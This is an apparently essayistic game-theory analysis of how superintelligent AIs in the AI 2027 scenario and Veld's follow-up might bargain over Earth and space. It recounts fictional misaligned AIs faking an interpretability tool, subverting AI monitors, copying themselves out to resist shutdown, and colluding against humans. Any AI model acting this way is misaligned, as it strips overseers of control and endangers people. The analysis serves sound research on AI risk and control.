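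Some Chinese citizens may well prefer the result, since the government's fall begins with widespread pro-democracy protests and the bloodless coup leads to elections. But China then becomes one of many countries in a world government under obvious American control. Two bargainers can both gain from a deal that makes others worse off, and Nash's formula includes only the bargainers' gains.

### When both AIs want similar things

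The two AIs have much less to trade in the race ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe Agent-4's goals as a jumble of drives that roughly amount to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and preserving and growing its own collective. Its Chinese counterpart may have somewhat different goals, but nothing suggests that it cares less about stars or more about the Earth. If both AIs put the same weight on the Earth, swapping Earth for space can't help both of them, so they lose nothing by splitting everything 65/35.

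The AIs' goals also explain why humans do so badly in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, one AI cares about the Earth and the other gives it up for little in return. In the race ending, neither cares. Kokotajlo and Lifland are uncertain about this, and think it quite plausible that an AI like Agent-4 would care somewhat about human well-being. Even slight concern could have changed the outcome. By the earlier rough estimate, delaying expansion by ten years loses about six ten-millionths of the spoils. If sparing humanity caused a delay that long, an AI that valued human survival at even one millionth of the spoils would spare it. If only one of the two AIs cared that much, it could compensate the other with a tiny amount of space.

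Similar goals can also create a different kind of gain, because two AIs that both want knowledge can use the same discovery. Suppose a unit of resources is worth 1 to an AI when spent on its own private projects, and 0.6 to each AI when spent on shared research. If they divide everything 65/35 and work alone, Agent-5 gets 0.65 and DeepCent-2 gets 0.35. Both do better if Agent-5 spends 20% of the total on its private projects and the remaining 80% goes to shared research. Agent-5 then gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and DeepCent-2 gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

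Pooling benefits two parties only if shared research is worth more than half as much to them as private projects. With more parties, pooling can be worthwhile even for a good that each values only slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of people who value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a common good. By pooling, they get a million times as much of the common good as each would get alone, so everyone is a thousand times better off. Two AIs can at most double what they get from each unit they contribute.

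### Blending goals or dividing territory

In the race ending, Consensus-1 blends both AIs' goals instead of drawing borders in space. The LessWrong entry *Value handshakes* describes this kind of trade between superintelligences with a story by Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and when they meet they are tempted to fight. Fighting has drawbacks, including the chance that it leaves the winner too weak to resist someone else.

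If they build a joint successor instead, the simplest way to combine their goals is a weighted sum, the form the economist John Harsanyi recommended for group decisions. The successor would maximise w times the paperclips plus (1 − w) times the thumbtacks.

A successor that puts 65% weight on paperclips and 35% on thumbtacks would make only paperclips, because each unit of matter makes either one paperclip, worth 0.65 to it, or one thumbtack, worth 0.35. The thumbtack AI would get nothing, so it would rather fight, which gives it at least some chance. At a weight of exactly 50%, the successor would have no reason to prefer any split over another.

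Critch (2017) identified this difficulty in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which considers two nations sharing one very powerful AI. Every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the two sides' expected satisfaction, but when the set of possible deals has a flat edge, the weights can't pick out one point on that edge. He suggested changing each side's utility function slightly so that the edge curves. For example, the successor could maximise 0.65 times the logarithm of the American share plus 0.35 times the logarithm of the Chinese share. That total is largest at exactly 65/35, so the shares of territory match the weights.

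The AIs' shares of space needn't match their weights in Consensus-1 if the split depends on how much each AI values additional territory. If each AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, weights of 65/35 produce a split of about 78/22, and a 65/35 split requires weights of about 58/42. So even if the race ending had given the weights, readers couldn't have worked out how much of space each side's goals received.

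The same problem affects the trade between the Earth and space. If Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 built a successor to maximize a weighted sum of their values, any positive weight on the American side would give it the Earth, which is the efficient choice. But if the American side put half of all value on the Earth, all of space would go to DeepCent-2 when the American weight was below two thirds, and to the American side when it was above. At exactly two thirds, every split of space would give the same total, so the weighted sum couldn't single out the 35% in Nash's solution.

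In principle, a joint successor can't do worse than two separate territories, because it could always choose to divide the territory. It can do better if some resources serve both sets of goals, as with shared research, or if separate owners would waste resources guarding a border. Two owners who could sign reliable contracts for joint projects would get most of the same benefits.

Blending the two AIs' goals works out worse than dividing territory if the AIs write the wrong goals or the wrong formula into the blend. Agent-4 still has a lot of philosophy to do before it knows which of its drives are its real goals. If it fixed its current goals in Consensus-1, it might lose the chance to revise them, whereas with its own territory it could keep revising them. *AI 2027 Response* also warns that the merger itself may fail.

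Differences in belief cause another problem. Critch proved that Harsanyi's weighted sum describes every efficient policy when both sides share the same beliefs, but not when their beliefs differ. The later *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) extends the point to an AI that serves several principals. Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

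A robot that gives Alice and Bob equal, fixed weights would always cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them. But both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can produce this result, so the robot has to change its weights as it learns, in proportion to how well each person predicted what it would see. If it starts with equal weights and sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, or 0.9 to his 0.1. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20.

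Two AIs might disagree in the same way about how fast they can settle distant galaxies or whether anyone already lives there. If they built a successor with fixed weights, they would lose the chance to bet on the answer. They would also lose it with a fixed border, unless the treaty let some galaxies change hands once the AIs learned the answer. Critch's result assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Two superintelligences that could check each other's evidence might have few such disagreements left. Harsanyi's formula would then be enough, as long as the AIs also solved the problem of the flat edge.

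## What could stop the two AIs from agreeing?

In every example so far, both AIs would prefer some splits to war. Fearon gave two reasons why rational sides can still end up fighting. One side may expect the other to grow stronger and then break the deal, and each side can gain by hiding or exaggerating its strength. Two AIs could also fail to agree if they commit in advance to demands that add up to more than the whole.

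Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that researchers had relied too much on hidden strength to explain wars between states. Fighters in a long civil war usually learn each other's strengths within a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In the 1930s, Britain kept making concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, then went to war once it was surer of his aims, because it did not want to meet them. Superintelligences may learn each other's strengths faster than people do, so the causes of war that don't depend on secrets matter most here.

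### When the weaker side is losing ground

A commitment problem arises when both sides know that one of them will later be able to gain by breaking a deal. Powell showed that such problems can cause war when the balance of power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

Suppose the Chinese AI has a 40% chance of winning a war now but will have only a 10% chance later. War destroys nothing, the winner takes everything, and the spoils are worth 1 in the present and 10 in the future. If the Chinese AI fights now, it can expect 40% of 11, or 4.4. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most all of the present spoils, worth 1. Later, the American AI only has to give it what it could expect to win by fighting then, which is 10% of 10, or 1. Peace is worth at most 2, so the Chinese AI attacks.

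If war would destroy anything they value, both AIs would gain from a lasting promise of about 40% for the Chinese AI. But the American AI would have no reason to keep giving it 40% once the Chinese AI could win only 10% by force.

In general, the declining side fights if the fall in its win probability, multiplied by the value of the future, is larger than the part of the present that it couldn't expect to win by fighting. Here the first number is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the second is 0.6.

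Speed matters because the stronger side can keep the peace by giving the weaker side some of what is produced now. Suppose there are many periods, each worth 1, and the periods after the current one are always worth 10 in total. If the Chinese AI's chance of winning a war falls from 40% to 34% in the first period, the American AI can barely make up for it by handing over that period's whole output. A larger first drop means war. The fall from 40% to 10% could happen peacefully over five periods, but the Chinese AI would have to receive everything produced in the first four.

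In *AI 2027*, the two AIs have little to hand over now, because nearly all the spoils are in space and neither can reach them yet. If only the future counts, the weaker Chinese AI keeps the peace only if war is destructive and it expects a share of what peace saves. The next table assumes that its chance of winning a war will fall to 10%, and shows how high that chance has to be today for it to prefer fighting now to waiting for a worse deal.

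| Share of the spoils that a war destroys | The American AI dictates the later deal | Nash's solution sets the later deal | Outside option principle, equal patience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Above 10% | Above 10% | Above 10% |
| 10% | Above 10% | Above 16% | Above 21% |
| 30% | Above 10% | Above 31% | Above 53% |
| 50% | Above 10% | Above 60% | Never |

If the American AI can dictate terms later, the destruction a war would cause doesn't deter the Chinese AI from attacking now, because it reduces the value of fighting today and the later American offer by the same proportion.

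A side that is already weak also has less to lose by waiting. With a fifth of OpenBrain's compute and an exponent of 1, DeepCent-2 has a 17% chance of winning a war in July 2028. Under Nash's solution, it would attack only if war destroyed little. The danger was probably greater in December 2027, when the two companies' AIs were about equally capable and China could still hope to win. In *AI 2027*, China considers war that month if it can't get a mutual slowdown. If its chance of winning was 50% and it expected that to fall to 10%, it should have attacked unless it thought war would destroy more than about 44% of the spoils. A nuclear war might well destroy that much.

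A slowdown would have solved the problem by stopping the shift in power. The easiest version to check was a moratorium on running AI chips, since inspectors can see whether chips are switched off. Each country would assume that the other had a few hidden clusters, but a cluster with 5% of the previous compute could do research only about 5% as fast. In the long run, the moratorium would favor whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

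The talks failed for political reasons. Neither government wanted to look as if it was giving in, and neither believed that the technology could guarantee the other's honesty. The United States also had less to gain from stopping because its position was improving, and its cyberattacks on DeepCent sped up that improvement.

### Why doesn't the stronger AI stall?

If the American advantage is growing, Safer-4 could drag out the talks until DeepCent-2 has almost no chance of winning a war. Suppose Safer-4 has an 83% chance of winning now and would have a 99% chance after a delay, and a war would destroy 30% of the spoils. Nash's bargaining formula gives Safer-4 73% of the spoils now and 84% later. Safer-4 should therefore stall, because DeepCent-2 would get only 12% of the spoils by fighting now and 16% by accepting the worse deal later.

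If a war would destroy only 10%, fighting now is worth 15% to DeepCent-2 and the later deal only 6%, so DeepCent-2 would attack if it saw that Safer-4 was stalling. Safer-4 expects 75% from that war and 80% from a deal today, so it should settle at once. The prospect of a less destructive war can therefore lead to an earlier deal, because it makes the weaker side's threat to fight believable.

*AI 2027* doesn't explain why Safer-4 settles in July 2028 instead of waiting. One possible reason is that a long delay could end in a war that neither AI wanted. In the example with 30% destruction, stalling is worse than settling if the risk of such a war, fought at today's odds, is above about 42%. Another possible reason is that Safer-4's overseers have an election to win.

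Safer-4 may have had little left to gain. Once neither AI could improve its algorithms further, Safer-4's lead would depend on chips and factories, and a ratio of 5 to 1 might last for years.

The race ending is harder to explain, because the two AIs make their pact against the humans in 2028 but reach their final deal only in 2029. *AI 2027* describes no mechanism that enforces the pact. In between, Agent-5 had the time and the motive to abandon DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 would have done better to demand a binding deal at the start, while it could still expose Agent-5 to people who could act on the warning.

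Consensus-1 is supposed to solve the commitment problem because, once it runs much of each country's hardware, a side that broke the deal would have to fight its own machines as well as its rival's. This protects DeepCent-2 only if it takes effect before the odds shift much further against it. The replacement chips are still a minority in October 2028, three months after the deal, but both sides can replace their most important chips first, which makes cheating riskier sooner. DeepCent-2 has to worry only about how far its position slips before the protection takes effect, because afterwards a growing American lead no longer gives Safer-4 an easy way to take back its promises.

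### Would a lead in AI shift the odds that much?

Fearon doubts that it would, at least between states with nuclear weapons. He contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

To win safely, a country with advanced AI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop every one that the rival launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely. Such an attack needs thousands of parts to work on the first try, and nobody can rehearse it at full scale. The defender has many cheap ways to make it harder, such as decoys, command systems cut off from outside networks, or bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance.

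North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk can win.

In the bargaining model, this means war stays very destructive however far one side pulls ahead. The table above shows that the weaker side then has little reason to attack early, as long as it can expect a share of what avoiding war saves.

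In *AI 2027*, officials on both sides believe the opposite, and the LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues for it. The essay applies the two causes of war from Fearon's 1995 article and concludes that they create a significant risk of preemptive war before any state has superintelligence, mainly through commitment problems. The two views differ over what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal.

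A mistaken belief could be enough to start a war. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from the technology, whether or not they are right. He thinks the most important path from the AI race to war is a preventive attack to halt a rival's progress. He also points out that China might be content to let America develop the technology first and then copy the results.

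Fearon writes about states and offers no considered view on AIs that act for themselves. His argument applies better to Safer-4, which has American cities to protect, than to Agent-5. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. DeepCent-2 may not need to do either, since China has already let it into its military.

### Surprise attacks and risky concessions

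Powell found the same mechanism behind two other kinds of war. In one, striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose the American AI wins 90% of the time if it attacks first, 60% if its rival does, and 75% if both attack at once, and any war destroys 20% of the spoils. If both attack at once, war is worth 60% of the spoils to the American AI and 20% to the Chinese one, so both would prefer a 70/30 split. But a surprise attack is worth more than that split to either side, 72% to the American AI and 32% to the Chinese one, so each is tempted to attack during the talks and neither can promise not to.

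No split satisfies both in this example, because 72% and 32% add up to 104%. If war destroyed 30% instead, the two figures would be 63% and 28%, which leaves room for a deal. The small drones that *AI 2027* imagines near enemy datacenters are dangerous because they can prevent a deal, since they do the most damage when the other side isn't expecting them.

Wars can also be fought over something that itself brings power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever gives up such a thing gets weaker and can expect further demands. DeepCent-2's weights are similar. Showing them to the Americans might have settled whether DeepCent-2 was misaligned, but might also have given them a copy of China's best AI. A concession that clears up doubts can therefore make the commitment problem worse.

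Powell also argues that a prize nobody can divide is a commitment problem, since the two sides could draw lots for it if they could trust the loser to accept the result. Culp's lottery between the two AIs has this problem. The survivor would need a way to make sure the loser was gone, and any tool that could delete an AI on demand might tempt one of them to use it before the draw. There is no more powerful third party to enforce the result.

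Peace can also fail because it takes too many resources to maintain. Powell shows that states may fight if deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, also lists this among the reasons why rational sides fight. If the two AIs had to use 20% of the spoils to guard their borders in space, and a war would destroy only 10%, no split could leave both better off than war. A shared enforcer such as Consensus-1 would free most of the resources needed for guarding.

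Finally, a state may not act as a single unit. Powell describes wars that happen because factions within a country can't bind themselves to share power at home. Beijing and DeepCent-2 are in a similar position. If Chinese leaders learned about the real treaty, they would know their own AI had agreed to let their government fall. They might fight even at terrible odds, since peace would also remove them from power. The deal in the slowdown ending is stable partly because Beijing doesn't know about it.

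### What the AIs hide from each other

Secrets can cause war even when power isn't shifting. Suppose Safer-4 thinks there is a 20% chance that DeepCent-2 has hidden weapons. DeepCent-2 would have a 40% chance of winning a war with them and a 10% chance without them. If war destroys 30% of the spoils, DeepCent-2 will hold out for 28% if it has the weapons and accept 7% if it doesn't.

Safer-4 could offer 28% and keep 72% for certain. If it offers 7%, it has a four-in-five chance of keeping 93% and a one-in-five chance of a war worth 42% to it, for an average of about 83%. So it makes the low offer and risks a war that both AIs would have preferred to avoid. It would make the 28% offer only if it thought a strong rival was more than about 41% likely.

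DeepCent-2 would want to claim to be strong whether or not it was. Fearon showed that this incentive to bluff makes a claim uninformative when making it carries no penalty. On 21 July 1914, Russia warned the German ambassador that it would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering" from the Russians. The American President in *AI 2027* makes the same kind of judgment about China's vague threats.

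A side can make its claims more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing troops. But Fearon points out that the most effective actions often raise the risk of war.

A side can also lose some of its strengths by revealing them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies. The Russians had little reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and states rarely publish their war plans because a surprised enemy is easier to beat. If DeepCent-2 proved its strength by showing Safer-4 where its drones were, Safer-4 could destroy them.

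Superintelligences might do better than states at this. If the two AIs pooled what they knew, they should reach the same estimate of the odds, just as two rational governments would. They could jointly build a sealed machine that studies both sides' secrets and reports only a win probability. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk have modeled agents that can see each other's programs. In their model, an agent can reveal a secret on condition that the other has committed not to exploit it, and under some conditions this lets them avoid needless losses.

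The two AIs might still disagree about the odds of winning a war after sharing everything they know. Fearon notes in a 2025 chapter that nobody has real test data for a war of this kind, so even a very good forecaster would have to rely on simulations full of assumptions. If Agent-5 thought it would win 90% of the time, DeepCent-2 thought its own chance was 40%, and war would destroy 20% of what they were dividing, their minimum demands would add up to 104% of it, as in the example of surprise attack. To reach a deal, each would need to suspect that its own simulations overstated its chances.

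The two AIs also have reason to hide what they want. In the earlier trade of the Earth for space, an American side that put half of all value on the Earth got only 35% of space under Nash's solution. If DeepCent-2 believed the American side put only 5% of value on the Earth, Safer-4 would get 63%. That would raise the American side's satisfaction from 0.675 to about 0.82, so Safer-4 has a motive to act as if its overseers hardly cared about the Earth. DeepCent-2 could exaggerate too, by pretending to care about the Chinese government and demanding a lot in return for abandoning it. In *AI 2027*, it instead admits at the outset that it doesn't care about China at all. This seems to be poor bargaining, unless Safer-4 already knew.

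### Can DeepCent-2 check Agent-5's work?

Culp's main objection to the race ending is that DeepCent-2 can't tell whether Agent-5 is deceiving it. Agent-5 is smarter and could hide a flaw in Consensus-1 that DeepCent-2 would never find. Culp compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay the full price of a good one. DeepCent-2 would likewise want a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps larger than Agent-5 would agree to.

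DeepCent-2 could still accept a deal it didn't fully trust. Under Culp's odds, war is worth 10% of the spoils to it, while Nash's formula gives it 35%. If a rigged Consensus-1 would leave it with nothing, it should take the deal as long as it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that Consensus-1 isn't rigged. That threshold falls as its prospects in a war get worse.

A more generous offer would help less than it seems. An honest Agent-5 could promise as much as 60% and still do as well as it would in a war, and DeepCent-2 would then need only a 17% chance that Agent-5 was honest to accept. But a dishonest Agent-5 could promise 60% just as easily, because it wouldn't intend to keep the promise, so DeepCent-2 might reasonably trust a very good offer less than an ordinary one.

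So DeepCent-2 needs some way to inspect the design. *AI 2027* has evidence both for and against this being possible. In the slowdown ending, people can no longer follow Safer-3's thinking, but the older Safer-2 can, and the plan is for each AI to check its smarter successor. This suggests that a weaker AI can check a stronger one if the gap is small and the stronger one was built to be readable.

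In the race ending, Agent-5 gives its overseers a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Older AIs are also supposed to monitor Agent-5, but by mid-2028 it has completely subverted that system. DeepCent-2 is more suspicious than the humans and knows what to look for, but Agent-5 has already evaded monitoring by other AIs.

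DeepCent-2 could insist on a design simple enough for it to understand, or write the parts that protect its own share. That might be possible for a treaty with a few clear terms, but it is much harder for a successor that combines two complicated sets of goals. Culp guesses there is about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transfer them with over 99% accuracy. He also gives Agent-4 only a 7.4% chance of aligning Agent-5 well enough in the one month the story allows. If Agent-4 could barely vouch for an AI it built itself, DeepCent-2 would have even more trouble vouching for one its rival helped build.

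Culp's objection is weaker in the slowdown ending because the two AIs are closer in ability and the deal divides property instead of blending goals.

### Commitment races

Even if both AIs know the odds and have a reliable way to enforce a deal, they still have to choose a split. Under Culp's odds, Agent-5's share could fall anywhere from 40% to 90%. If Agent-5 visibly binds itself to accept no less than 89%, DeepCent-2 does best to take the remaining 11%, since war is worth only 10% to it. If DeepCent-2 binds itself first to a share of 59%, Agent-5 does best to settle for 41%.

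Each AI therefore wants to bind itself before the other does. Kokotajlo has called this a commitment race, and he worried that AIs might rush into commitments before thinking about the consequences. If both bind themselves at about the same time, their demands add up to 148% and they go to war.

| | DeepCent-2 stays flexible | DeepCent-2 demands 59% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent-5 stays flexible** | 65/35 | 41/59 |
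| **Agent-5 demands 89%** | 89/11 | War, worth 40 and 10 |

If either AI expects the other to stay flexible, it prefers to commit to not giving way. If they must choose at the same moment and neither can predict the other, neither gains by changing its strategy when each commits 96% of the time. Both then commit, and go to war, in about 92% of cases. Giving way to a committed rival earns an AI only one point more than war, so it risks little by committing.

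Milder demands make war much less likely. If Agent-5 demanded 80% and DeepCent-2 demanded 50%, each would bind itself to its demand 60% of the time, and war would follow in 36% of cases. The demands still add up to more than 100%, but an AI that gave way would now get ten percentage points more than it would from war.

A commitment works only if the other side can see and believe it. This might favor DeepCent-2, even though Agent-5 became superintelligent first. Agent-5 could probably understand DeepCent-2 well enough to know it would not back down, while DeepCent-2 couldn't be sure about Agent-5. DeepCent-2 could also refuse to find out what Agent-5 had committed to, which would remove Agent-5's reason for committing early.

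Another reply is to resist harsh demands some of the time, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has recommended a rule of this kind. Suppose DeepCent-2 thinks 65/35 is fair and Agent-5 demands 80%. If DeepCent-2 accepts 62% of the time and fights otherwise, Agent-5 can expect just under 65%, so it gains nothing by asking for more. If Agent-5 asks for only 70%, DeepCent-2 can accept 83% of the time. Refusing every unfair offer would also remove the incentive to ask for more, but then an honest disagreement about fairness would always end in war.

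Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think intelligence alone would not prevent such clashes, so they have also studied ways to make them less destructive. The two AIs could agree in advance that if their demands conflict, they will hold Culp's 80/20 lottery instead of fighting. Both would then do better in a clash than the 40 and 10 they expect from war. But making a clash less destructive also makes harsh demands more attractive. In the example, both AIs would always bind themselves, so they would always end up with the lottery. That is much better for DeepCent-2 than a race that usually ends in war, but worse than the 35% it could have had if both had stayed flexible.

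In *AI 2027*, the AIs avoid a race by letting something like a game-theoretic calculation set the shares. This works only if they agree on which calculation to use. Agent-5 could sincerely bind itself to a proportional split, which gives it 80%, while DeepCent-2 just as sincerely bound itself to an equal one. Each would be following a recognized rule, but their claims would add up to 130%, and they would go to war over the extra 30%.

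## How does a later scenario from the same group divide the resources?

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), also published by the AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the strongest side gets only a quarter of space. A Chinese AI gets 50%, an escaped American AI gets 25%, and the AI that serves the United States and its allies gets the remaining 25%. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI gets "most".

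Steven Veld wrote the scenario during a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the AI Futures Project published it on 11 January 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and broadly agree that the events are at least plausible.

Veld keeps the timeline of *AI 2027* but makes two main changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind it. Agent-4, which lets OpenBrain shut it down in the original's slowdown ending, now fights back. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts more competently, and AIs are better at manipulating people.

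### Who bargains, and with what

In September 2027, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. At DeepCent the copy meets Deep-1, a misaligned AI that DeepCent made from an earlier stolen OpenBrain model. The two merge their operations so that neither can easily betray the other. Agent-4's research insights improve Deep-1 so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

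Elaris Labs absorbs NeuroMorph, and its aligned AI, Elara-3, concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. The President has Agent-4 shut down and transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but by then Agent-4 has secretly copied itself onto computers around the world. In November it leaks its own weights and offers its help to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Iran, start using it.

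| Party | Strength in December 2027 | What it can threaten | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elara-3, aligned, for the US and its allies | A narrow lead in AI and far more compute than its rivals | To become superintelligent and defeat the other two | 25% of space and a free hand on Earth |
| Deep-2, misaligned, Chinese | China's compute and the trust of its leaders | To use much of China's military technology, though not its nuclear weapons | 50% of space |
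| Agent-4, misaligned, escaped | Copies in many countries and an edge in hacking | To use drones, missiles and engineered viruses | 25% of space |

Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate they have a 10% chance of taking over the world, mostly by turning humans against each other. If they wait, America's compute will soon put Elara-3 far ahead. On 4 December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacenter, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but does not escalate further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 now think a world war is unlikely, so they contact Elara-3 and propose a deal.

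Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty. As in *AI 2027*, the AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. The signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute until enough of Consensus-1's special chips exist.

### Why the strongest side gets a quarter

Veld writes that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, so they are asking for more than is "fair". He says they get it partly because Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would bring. Elara-3 is also as risk-averse as the people it represents, so it prefers a small share of the universe to a chance of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral. They expect America to make them irrelevant if they merely survive, and they consider a chance at whole galaxies worth the risk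 of annihilation.

The two misaligned AIs do divide their 75% by strength. A footnote explains that Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any country that hosts Agent-4.

The 10% estimate allows a comparison between the deal and the bargaining model. In the earlier example, where the American side had a 90% chance of winning and war destroyed 30% of the spoils, Nash's solution gave it 78%. A 25% share is far below even the 63% it could expect from fighting, so an American side that cared only about how much space it got would go to war.

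The deal therefore fits the model only if the American side also wants other things. The next table keeps the same odds and varies the American side's preferences, which are all invented. The 30% destruction counts as a 30% chance that nobody wins.

| What the American side wants | Smallest share of space it would accept | Its share under Nash's solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space only, with every galaxy worth the same | 63% | 78% |
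| Space only, but an eighth of it is half as good as all of it | 25% | 55% |
| Space, and to avoid war deaths that it counts as 20% of the spoils | 43% | 68% |
| Space, and to avoid war deaths that it counts as 106% of the spoils | 0% | 25% |
| Half of all value on the Earth | 26% | 60% |
| 74% of all value on the Earth | 0% | 25% |

Risk aversion alone doesn't reduce the American share to 25%. In the second row, the American side is so averse to risk that it would just about accept a quarter of space, but Nash's solution still gives it 55%. To get 25%, it has to care about deaths slightly more than about all of space, or put about three quarters of all value on the Earth. A side with milder versions of both preferences would also get about 25% if it put half of all value on the Earth and counted the deaths as another third of everything it valued.

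None of this is absurd for a government facing engineered viruses that might kill billions of people. But it means Veld's percentages depend much more on what Americans care about than on how strong they are.

The deal also rewards a threat, which an aligned AI has good reason not to do. In the scenario, Elara-3 tells American leaders that dismissing such threats might normally be rational, but that Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't fear retaliation as humans do.

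That argument supports a smaller concession than the one Elara-3 makes. Fighting now gives Agent-4 and Deep-2 a 10% chance of everything, while waiting gives them almost nothing, so their threat to attack if they get no deal is believable. But a risk-neutral AI would rather have a certain 30% than a 10% chance of everything. Elara-3 would have reason to believe that they would reject 30% and fight for 75% only if they had some way to bind themselves to doing so.

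### What a third party changes

America's lead unites its opponents. Veld points out that without cooperation, both Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably end up powerless relative to the United States. Many of the countries that take in Agent-4 do so because they fear America will leave them behind.

Tullock's formula shows how much such an alliance could matter. Suppose the American side has a strength of 60, Deep-2 has 25 and Agent-4 has 15. With an exponent of 2, America wins 81% of the time if all three fight each other, but only 69% if the other two fight as one side with a strength of 40. With an exponent of 1, America wins 60% of the time either way. So an alliance improves the weaker sides' combined odds when the exponent is above 1, which is also when they do worse fighting separately.

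A third party can also make a weak side valuable. Suppose three AIs have strengths of 45, 35 and 20, and whichever group has more than half the total strength takes everything. Any two can beat the third, so the AI with a strength of 20 is as useful a partner as the one with 45.

The Shapley value, a formula by Lloyd Shapley, turns this into shares. The players join a group one at a time, and each gets credit for what it adds to the group's expected winnings. A player's share is its average credit over every possible order. In this example, the second AI to join completes a winning pair and gets all the credit, and the first and third get none. Each AI is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the winnings.

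Strength doesn't affect how the resources are divided until one side can win alone. If the strongest AI's strength grew from 45 to 51 while the total stayed at 100, its share of the resources would jump from a third to all of them.

The same method applies to Elara-3, Deep-2 and Agent-4. In keeping with the odds above, suppose that Elara-3 can expect 63% of the spoils if it fights both others, and that Deep-2 and Agent-4 can expect 7% together and nothing alone. Suppose also that Elara-3 and Deep-2 could together expect 90% if they fought Agent-4, and that Elara-3 and Agent-4 could together expect 78% if they fought Deep-2. These last two figures are guesses.

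Agent-4 adds nothing in the two orders where it joins first, 15 points when it joins Elara-3, 7 when it joins Deep-2, and 10 in the two orders where it joins last. The average over all six orders is 7%. The same calculation gives Deep-2 13% and Elara-3 80%.

In this example, adding a third party doesn't hurt the strongest side. Elara-3 gets slightly more than the 78% it would get if the other two bargained as one, because it can play them off against each other.

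In the scenario, Elara-3 never tries to win Deep-2 over with a better offer. It could have offered Deep-2 55% of space, kept 45% and left Agent-4 with nothing, which would have given both Elara-3 and Deep-2 more space than the actual deal. The danger is that Agent-4 would still have its drones and viruses and no reason to hold back. Deep-2 might also expect Elara-3 to betray it next, once it no longer had Agent-4 as an ally. Veld thinks Deep-2 and Agent-4 stay loyal because neither can seize power alone. That explains why they don't attack each other, but not why neither would accept a better offer from Elara-3.

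Three-way deals are hard to keep stable because every split leaves some pair that could do better together. In the example with strengths of 45, 35 and 20, two AIs could abandon an equal split and take half each. The excluded AI could then offer one of them 60%, and the AI that lost its partner could make an even better offer. The three AIs therefore need something like Consensus-1 to keep the bargaining from restarting.

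If any one of the three can ruin everything for everyone, nobody can be left out, and a failure to agree leaves each with nothing. Nash's solution then gives each a third. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargained as a single party, the Americans would get half instead of a third. The misaligned AIs' combined two thirds is the closest any of these methods comes to Veld's 75% without assumptions about American values, but this method doesn't explain why Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4.

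### Readers' objections

*StanislavKrym's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, asks for a fuller explanation of the 50% and 25% shares. It argues that if Deep-2 had gained power by studying Agent-4 instead of cooperating with it, humanity and Deep-2 could have destroyed each other, so each should get half. To get more, Deep-2 and Agent-4 would have to commit in advance to destroying the world unless they received a bigger share. A footnote adds that they might instead be able to survive a world war.

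The figure of one half depends on the assumption that a war would destroy everything. The point about commitment is stronger, because Veld describes no mechanism that would make the two AIs fight when each could have a decent share.

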